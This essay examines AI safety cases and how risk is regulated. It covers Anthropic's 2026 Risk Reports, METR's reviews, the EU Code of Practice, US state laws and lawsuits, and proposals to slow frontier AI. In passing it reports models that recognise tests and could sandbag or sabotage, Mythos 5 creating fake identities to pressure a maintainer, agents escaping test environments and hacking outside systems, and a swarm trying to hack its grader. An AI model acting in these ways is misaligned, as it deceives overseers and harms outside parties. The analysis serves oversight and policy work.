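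An inability argument covers everyone, even a thief who steals the weights, because nobody can extract an ability that the model does not have. But the argument holds only while the model lacks that ability. Within two years of the template's publication, Anthropic's Mythos system had found the software vulnerabilities described earlier, so the company can no longer use a cyber inability argument for its strongest models.

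Tests also become less informative as models improve. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. When a model passes almost every task, the results establish a minimum level of capability but no longer an upper limit.

### When the model can do it

A developer whose model has a dangerous ability can argue instead that its safeguards will stop people from using that ability. The evidence comes from testers who attack the safeguards, as in the misuse case by Clymer and colleagues described earlier.

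This is harder to prove because the developer has to account for attackers who use methods its testers never thought of. One jailbreak that spreads online can quickly invalidate the argument, so the developer must also show that it would notice and fix the failure quickly. The safeguards also have to be running: a case that relied on Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers would have failed during the 11 months when they were off for some contractors, however thoroughly they had been tested. A thief could run the stolen model without any filter, so the developer needs a separate argument about security.

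An AI model can cause some harms without an attacker. For example, an agent that writes code inside a company might sabotage that code or weaken the training of its successor. The developer can argue that the model would not do this, using evidence from its training, its behavior in tests and its internal workings. Evaluators can observe an ability when a model completes a task, but a disposition may appear only in circumstances they never create. No sensible company would test a model by giving it a real chance to do lasting damage, yet its behavior in that situation matters most. A model might also behave well in thousands of tests only because it thinks someone is watching.

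Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) anticipates this change of argument. While sabotage by AI is merely plausible, Anthropic thinks a developer's case can rely heavily on what its models cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects the case to include some combination of restricted access, monitoring, proof that models cannot commit sabotage unnoticed, and evidence that they lack the propensity to deceive. By the time AI dramatically accelerates research, models may have produced much of the analysis in the safety case, so Anthropic wants developers to consider the possibility that the models manipulated the evidence.

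### The Nimrod that was "safe anyway"

On September 2, 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air on a routine mission over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe, according to *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013), a speech by the lawyer who led the official review.

The safety case for the RAF's Nimrod was finished in March 2005 after almost four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the Haddon-Cave review's findings in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The review, quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, concludes that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

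The people who were supposed to find out whether the aircraft was safe widely assumed that it was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because a fault that destroys one aircraft in a fleet every 40 years on average has a 47% chance of causing no losses in 30 years.

Haddon-Cave (2017) later described a culture of "paper safety", with long and obscure documents, routine outsourcing, too little input from the people who operated the aircraft, and audits that checked only whether everyone had followed the process. The review proposed keeping safety cases but renaming them "Risk Cases", so that authors would start by looking for danger. Lord Cullen, who had led the Piper Alpha inquiry, made a similar point in a report on a rail crash, writing that safety cases were meant as "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in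 themselves" (quoted in Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*).

An AI company faces the same temptation. It usually wants to use a model before it has finished arguing that the model is safe, and it can point to millions of users who have suffered no catastrophic harm.

### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report as an argument

Anthropic's policy requires it to publish Risk Reports. The longest argument in the August report concerns misalignment in high-stakes settings. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on LessWrong, this argument covers models up to July 15, including Mythos 5 and an internal system called Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall.

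The report has eight main claims, which the table groups by the work they do.

| Kind of claim | What Anthropic claims |
|---|---|
| The models cannot | They are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities" |
| The models would not, or would do little harm | Severe misalignment that runs through a model's behavior and has escaped notice is very unlikely. Expected harm is low from known misalignment, and from unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts |
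| The safeguards would hold | They are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment, and somewhat likely to prevent one from the hidden, pervasive kind |
| Nothing important is missing | The analysis of possible threats is sufficient, and there is little risk that someone has deliberately made a model misaligned |

Anthropic gives four kinds of evidence for its claim that hidden, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, an examination of how it trained these particular models, and an assessment of their behavior. It judges that the experience and the assessment each suggest such misalignment is "unlikely", and that the other two each suggest only that it is "somewhat unlikely". The experience with earlier models, like the Nimrod's 30 years of flying, is real evidence,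 but it is weakest on whatever is new in the latest model.

Weak pieces of evidence can together support a strong conclusion if their errors are independent. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has severe hidden misalignment, and its assessment would miss the problem one time in five. If the assessment finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. If a second, equally good assessment also finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.4%, provided its errors are independent of the first's. But if the model hides the problem from both in the same way, the chance stays near 2%, which is the same difficulty as with the two diesel generators.

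Anthropic rates the overall risk as "low", a rating that has risen over time. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible" in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. In an April 2026 update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic called it "very low, but higher than for previous models". The company also admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and warned that this standard of rigor would be insufficient for more capable models. It raised the rating to "low" in August after cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

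Anthropic attributes that last step to "increased uncertainty" following disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. A company should report a higher risk when it becomes less sure of its argument, as Anthropic did. But Anthropic's policy does not name a rating at which it would have to stop, whereas a nuclear inspector can compare an estimate with a limit set in advance.

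In the report, Claude, Anthropic's own model, also reviews the risk assessment. Claude may well catch mistakes in the reasoning, but it is hardly an independent reviewer of a document about whether models like it are trustworthy.

### Models that recognize tests

Anthropic lists as one limitation of its argument that its models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes. Tests can differ from real work in many small ways, and a capable model may notice these differences.

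Suppose a model sabotages one in 1,000 of the tasks it takes to be real and none of those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes nine tests in ten, evaluators will see sabotage in only one test in 10,000 and underestimate the danger tenfold. If it recognizes every test, they will see none. Running more of the same tests does not correct the estimate, because the model recognizes those just as often.

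Inability arguments also have this problem, since a model might deliberately fail a test of a dangerous skill. Training can make the problem worse. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, notes that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game them.

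Evaluations still catch bad behavior. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code, according to Anthropic's account as summarized alongside Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm. One such result is stronger evidence against the claim that a model would not misbehave than many clean results are for it. Developers can also study records of real use, where a model has fewer cues that it is being tested, but they may then discover harm only after it has happened.

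### Checking the argument from outside

METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February Risk Report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample and the coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

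METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests and several weeks of public experience had since indicated that the model could not do the work. The conclusion was probably right, but the safety case for it had failed. An internal reviewer who already believed the conclusion might not have noticed that failure.

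Safety cases usually cover one system in one use. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) proposes to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company as a whole, and then combine the results into public assessments of the industry. That is closer to what the public needs to know, since several systems can each pose an acceptable risk but together pose more than society would accept.

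The most ambitious attempt so far is METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed staff about 15 times and saw data on training, computing power, forecasts and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they neither asked to try those models themselves nor were given the chance. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its AI for free for the analysis.

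Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Their main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed, with much less confidence, that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

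The speed of progress, which the assessment measures, is only one input to a judgment about safety, but it affects how long any safety case stays valid. At twice the old pace, the six months that can pass between Risk Reports bring as much progress as a year did before.

### A tree without its lower branches

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. METR could reveal that evidence was redacted and which of its conclusions depended on it, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

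Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said they protected commercially sensitive details. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary to get the report at all, and suggests that Congress should see the full version. That seems sensible, because the risk of helping competitors is a reason to keep evidence from the public but not from a legislature or a regulator.

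Redaction can hide a developer's uncertainty. In its public report in August, Anthropic said the acceleration was below its threshold of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in the private version that its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. The public version therefore left out the most important uncertainty, which was whether the acceleration had passed the threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

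Outsiders could still draw conclusions from the published version of METR's report. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged from it that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, without having worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted report. Earlier that week, in a filing for its share sale, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

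METR's independence also has limits. It noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Partway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a smaller review in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing.

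Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the evidence could help malicious actors or competitors, so the company gives evaluators access much like an employee's and lets them publish reasoned conclusions. It also says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. Independent evaluation is a large improvement on a company checking its own work, but an evaluator that finds the argument inadequate can only say so.

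### How much doubt can the top claim carry?

Cotra thinks talk of verifying safety cases is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and companies' claims on the subject are too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence, as scientists do, and publish as much of it as possible so that others can judge the investigators too.

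This describes the state of the evidence well, but the structure is still useful because an empty branch in the tree shows which evidence is missing. Because of the burden of proof, a regulator who applied the nuclear rule would also have to refuse permission to run a system if the science could not yet support the claim that it will stay under control. Cotra's essay does not draw this conclusion.

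Even a good argument may be wrong, and that possibility is part of the risk. Suppose a developer argues that its model's yearly risk of causing a catastrophe is 0.01%, the limit in the earlier examples. It is 95% confident in the argument, and if the argument is wrong the risk is 1%. The overall risk is then

0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 1% ≈ 0.06%,

or six times the limit, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% doubt. To get within the limit, the developer could argue for a risk of 0.005% and reduce the chance of being wrong to 0.5%. If the case depended on five independent sub-claims, all of which had to be true, it would need about 99.9% confidence in each.

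The acceptable chance that the argument is wrong also shrinks as models become more capable. If a mistaken argument would mean a 10% risk instead of 1%, the developer could accept only about a 0.05% chance of being wrong. A stronger model therefore needs a better argument as well as better safeguards, just when the developer has to replace the inability argument with ones that are harder to prove.

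Sub-claims that an outcome is "somewhat likely" or "unlikely" express far less certainty than 99.9%. Some of Anthropic's claims back one another up, so the conclusion could hold even if some of them were false, and a fair calculation would give Anthropic credit for that. It would also have to allow for a flaw that several of the claims share, such as a model recognizing when it is being tested.

Anthropic would prefer third parties to judge these arguments. It suggests that auditors and standards organizations could begin on a voluntary basis, and that countries that later regulate should agree on standards of evidence so that developers do not gravitate to the government that is easiest to satisfy.

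## Law: who decides how much AI risk is acceptable

An official who reviews a safety case needs to know how much risk to accept. In nuclear power and aviation, regulators set a numerical limit. The AI laws and agreements of 2025 and 2026 mostly let developers set their own limits, and require them only to say how they decide and to keep their commitments.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers a voluntary way to comply. Its rules on severe risks are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, and the independent experts who led the drafting assumed these rules would apply to only about 5 to 15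 companies.

A company that signs must write down in advance how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. The Code names four dangers that every company must cover: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. For each, the company defines "risk tiers" based on what a model can do, much like the capability thresholds in companies' own frameworks. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached.

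The company must also explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, both for each danger and overall. The overall risk matters because four separate dangers, each with a 0.01% risk per year, together carry a risk of about 0.04% per year.

The judgment must include a safety margin, to allow for a model that becomes more capable after its assessment, tests that miss some of its abilities, and safeguards that people get around. The Code does not say how large the margin should be. Suppose a company accepts a yearly risk of 0.01%, but thinks its tests may understate the danger by a factor of two and its safeguards may fail three times as often as they did in testing. Multiplying the two factors gives a margin of six, so the company should aim for an estimated yearly risk below about 0.0017%.

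The company may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risks again. Before release, it must send the Commission's AI Office a report, similar to a safety case, that justifies its decision and describes the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

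CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that companies still decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, though setting the criteria beforehand keeps them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. This constraint is useful but loose, because the Code lets a company revise its framework if it records how and why. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, and gave its reasons.

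Suppose two companies each have the model from the earlier example, which can guide a novice through all five laboratory steps and poses a 1% yearly risk of an epidemic without safeguards. Each company states a criterion for acceptable risk and keeps to it. One accepts a yearly risk of 0.01%, so it needs strong safeguards. The other accepts 10%, so it could release the model without any, even with a generous safety margin.

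The AI Office could reject the careless company's justification, and a series of such decisions might eventually amount to a public standard. But the Code contains no figure for the office to start from, and companies may describe a risk as "moderate", or its probability as "unlikely", instead of giving a figure themselves.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The Code allows some comparison with earlier products, as the FDA does for medical devices. If a model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model, its developer can skip some of the work, such as giving independent evaluators free access after release.

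The conditions are stricter than those of the 510(k) route. The new model must score no higher than the reference on tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different way the new model could cause harm.

A developer must also know the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards well, so it will usually have to choose one of its own models rather than a careless competitor's. The reference must either have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared. If a developer skips parts of the assessment for a model, that model has arguably not gone through the full assessment and so could not serve as the next reference. If the AI Office reads the rule this way, the rule will prevent long chains of comparison like the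 one that led to the ASR XL hip.

The allowance for older models repeats a weakness of the 1976 device law, which accepted products already on sale without checking them. The Code does exclude a reference model if there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A developer that loses its reference model then has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. In that time, a company with four releases a year could bring out two more models.

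### Enforcement in late 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% would be €600 million.

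The Commission has few people to do this work. Its evaluation unit has 36 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), whereas the experts who led the Code's drafting had asked for 100 in its AI safety unit alone.

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. It has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models broke into outside organizations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) says the office sent these questions because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient.

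The incidents also raise the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The Code covers development, but it is a voluntary way of complying with the Act, so it can't extend what the Act covers.

By late November the Commission was still gathering information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes further questions to both companies about the number of incidents, their effects in Europe and any changes to safety practices. In an open letter, several civil-society groups and researchers, including Stuart Russell, urged the EU to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also warned that the strictest obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves. Even when a company has defined a tier well,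 the AI Office can't tell whether a model has reached it unless it can check the company's tests.

### Three American states

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have prohibited the release of a powerful model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which has no "unreasonable risk" test.

SB 53's main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Such a company must publish a framework explaining how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and decides whether its safeguards are adequate. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The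 definition sets a threshold for the severity of the harm but not for its probability.

SB 53 is stricter than some companies' frameworks on one point. It disregards information in a model's output only if the public can already get it from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't excuse its chatbot's answer by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same one.

SB 53 also makes a company's own promises legally enforceable, since California can fine it up to $1 million for breaking its published framework. This improves on voluntary policies, but it gives companies a reason to promise less. In February 2026, a month after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. The company gave other reasons for the change, and the timing alone does not show that the law influenced the decision.

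New York's legislature went further than California in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. The Paypers' November 2026 article *New York RAISE Act* reports that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

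The abandoned test was vague, so a developer could not have known in advance exactly how much risk a court would allow, but someone other than the developer would have set the limit. The amended law is easier to follow partly because it no longer addresses the hardest question, which is how much risk is acceptable.

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. Auditors could catch lapses such as the one with Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers. But if they check a company only against its own framework, a company with weak commitments will pass as long as it meets them.

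### The White House Accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and appoint a committee of independent directors to oversee the other three layers.

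Boeing's certification of the 737 MAX shows why separate layers of review are useful. But every layer in the accord checks whether the controls work, not whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards, so the companies would set any common standard for themselves.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

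| Instrument | What a developer must do about the level of risk | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Choose a level in advance, justify it and stay within it | The AI Office |
| SB 53 (California) | Publish its thresholds and follow its own framework | The state attorney general |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Not deploy a model that creates an unreasonable risk | The courts |
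| RAISE Act as amended | Much the same as in California | The state |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Much the same as in California | Independent auditors, from 2028 |
| White House Accord | Nothing specific | An outside auditor or evaluator, without legal force |

### The tugs without radios

American courts have long had a way to judge a company whose whole industry is careless. In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, and other tugs that received them took shelter. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had no working radios, and most tug companies did not supply radios to their tugs.

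In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tug owner liable for not equipping its tugs with working radio receivers, although only one tug line supplied them. Good receivers were cheap and fairly reliable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He concluded that the courts, not the industry, must ultimately decide what care requires.

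An AI company could not defend itself under this rule just by showing that it did as much as its competitors. If one of them ran an effective filter at modest cost, a court could ask why the others did not. The court could also require a precaution that no company had yet adopted.

However, the rule does not set a limit on risk. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand explained how to decide whether an owner had been careless. An owner is negligent if

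B < P × L,

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a monitoring system costs $200 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 0.15% to 0.1%. The precaution prevents an expected loss of $500 million a year, so a developer that refused to pay for it would be negligent. A developer that did pay could still be running ten times the 0.01% risk in the earlier examples. The duty resembles the one in the Edwards case, but it is weaker because the cost need only exceed the benefit to excuse the owner, not be grossly disproportionate to it.

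Negligence law also has practical weaknesses as a way to prevent catastrophes. Hand's court ruled four years after the barges sank, and a ruling after an engineered epidemic would come too late for the victims. A company worth $500 billion that caused $10 trillion of harm could pay for only a twentieth of it, so the threat of damages gives it too little reason to be careful.

Competitors could also matter when a court decides what caused the harm. A plaintiff normally has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness, and a developer could reply that the attacker would have used a rival's model instead. Courts do not always accept this kind of defense. For example, when two fires merge and burn down a house, each person who carelessly started one can be liable, even though either fire alone would have destroyed it.

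### The California lawsuits of November 2026

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court. They asked the court to act before a catastrophe happens by stopping the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta rely on California's Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful: developing AI that recursively improves itself; developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence; and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control. They also argue that the companies are creating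 a public nuisance.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins by alleging that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments in July and hacked an outside platform. It also alleges that AI agents gained access to an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The nonprofits quote the companies' leaders, including Amodei, who estimated a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly".

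As of November 13, no company had filed a response in court and no judge had ruled. Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately reply to reporters.

The nonprofits have sued both Anthropic, which leads the AI Safety Index, and companies near the bottom, so their case does not depend on which developer is the most careless. *The T.J. Hooper* would help them if the defendants argued that everyone in the industry takes similar risks. But Hand was deciding whether tugs should have carried a cheap device, whereas the nonprofits want a court to halt a whole kind of development. A judge would have to find that no available safeguards are good enough or decide which ones are.

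The executives' statements are limited as evidence. Amodei's 25% is a personal estimate for the future of AI as a whole, but a court would need to know how much risk comes from a particular company's next model. Even so, a company can't easily call a danger fanciful when its own chief executive has estimated its probability.

California's attorney general filed a separate suit on November 16. It alleges that OpenAI "endangered the public", according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). This claim is closer to the one in *The T.J. Hooper* because it concerns one company's precautions. The court may have to define "adequate", which California's legislature avoided doing in SB 53.

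Lawsuits may affect what companies do before any court rules. In September Florida, which was already suing OpenAI, asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it paused training of its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had additional safeguards. OpenAI had already paused a large training run over the summer, so it is unclear how much the filing changed.

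### Proposals for a public limit

A government could instead decide in advance how much AI risk to accept. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU said they would work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks, and 16 developers promised to define their own. The developers have made more progress than the governments, and earlier sections describe the results.

Researchers have proposed few numbers. The clearest is Russell's demand that companies keep the yearly chance of losing control of AI below one in a hundred million. This is 10,000 times stricter than Britain's upper limit of 1 in 10,000 for a person living near a nuclear site. But if loss of control killed everyone on Earth, Russell's limit would still allow about 80 deaths a year on average, and the British limit would allow about 800,000. A regulator therefore can't simply apply a limit designed to protect individuals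 to a danger that threatens everyone at once.

Other researchers want common categories before common numbers. In *Risk Tiers*, a 2025 paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Nicholas Caputo and colleagues argue for shared risk tiers for developers. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, which also comes largely from Oxford, Ziosi and colleagues sort the difficulties by cause and deliberately propose no solutions. The causes are missing scientific consensus, conflict with established risk management, and failure to carry out what experts already agree on. The distinction is useful to legislators, who can make a company follow an accepted practice but can't create a scientific consensus.

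The main objection to a numerical limit is that nobody can yet estimate the risk well enough to enforce it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, finds that the methods used for reactors suit AI poorly. It also finds no consensus on what counts as the "state of the art" risk modeling that the EU Code requires.

Suppose a regulator sets a risk limit of 0.01% a year and asks ten experts about a new model. Five estimate the risk at 0.001%, four at 0.005% and one at 1%. The median is 0.003%, which is within the limit, but the average is about 0.1%, which is about ten times the limit. The regulator's decision would depend on which figure it used and whether it believed the one pessimist. A company fined on this basis would have good grounds for an appeal.

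This is a strong argument against automatic fines, but a weaker one against having a public limit. The US nuclear regulator adopted its safety goals despite the flaws in its first large risk study, and most of Britain's nuclear limits only guide inspectors. Rough estimates can also settle clear cases. If all ten experts had put the risk above 0.1%, their disagreement about the exact figure would not have mattered.

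Regulators could also use broad risk bands instead of precise figures. Jackson and colleagues describe a method, adapted from nuclear risk assessment, in which assessors place each risk in a band and record their assumptions. If each band covered a hundredfold range, such as 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000, experts who disagreed by a factor of ten could often still agree on the band.

Some treaties, such as those on chemical weapons and landmines, ban an activity outright, so nobody has to estimate its risk. The nonprofits in California want a similar ban on superintelligence. To enforce a ban, inspectors must be able to recognize what it prohibits. They can identify a landmine by looking at it, but a training run that would produce superintelligence may look much like one that produces a better chatbot.

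The most practical course may be for governments to adopt the approach that Koessler and colleagues recommend to companies. A legislature would state publicly how much risk it accepts, and a regulator would use that figure to set binding capability thresholds and review them as the evidence improved. The public could then see how much risk the thresholds were meant to allow. But a threshold set by the EU or California would not bind a developer that operates in neither place.

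## The 2026 proposals for shared limits on capability

In the autumn of 2026, leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed limits that every major developer would observe at the same time. If they all observed these limits, a careful company would no longer fall behind by holding back. Anthropic gave the risk of falling behind as its reason for making its strictest promises depend on its competitors.

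### Amodei's plan for a slower pace

Amodei (2026) made the first proposal in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had two reasons for wanting companies to improve their models more slowly. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces their successors. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

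He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn from them how a dangerous one might behave. Researchers can learn this from today's models, so he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, as some banks do with government supervisors. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Karpf notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run OpenAI and SpaceX, responded favorably to the plan.

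In November Amodei outlined a law based on five principles. Three of them (risk assessments, tests and audits, and embedded evaluators) would mainly produce information about a developer's models. The other two would restrict what the developer could do. One would set speed limits meant to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and the other would slow the pace at the frontier generally. One of his proposals would make a company wait a set number of days after training a model that advanced the frontier before using it for AI research. If each model takes 90 days to build with its predecessor's help, a 30-day wait would stretch the cycle to at most 120 days, and to less if researchers made progress with the older model in the meantime.

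A fixed wait is fairly simple to specify, but it lasts as long whether or not anyone has learned to control the new model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to wait until they have made progress on controlling it. His proposal relies on a measure of how well a model predicts text.

### Perplexity and pretraining loss

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) by giving each possible token a probability. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. For each token, researchers calculate the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct one. The loss is the average of these numbers. Perplexity is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name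 for the loss.

Suppose a text has four tokens, and a model gives the correct ones probabilities of 50%, 25%, 80% and 40%. Then

loss = (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 + 0.92) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.80,

and the perplexity is about 2.2. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens. A better model would have a lower loss, but it could not reach zero on real text, because nobody can predict every word that someone will write.

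Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most methods for building AI use the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. OpenAI therefore published the losses of its own models, although this let competitors see how advanced its models were. The table uses figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The two middle columns are calculated from the definition, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

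| Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% to 51% | Further transformative abilities, which Pachocki expects |

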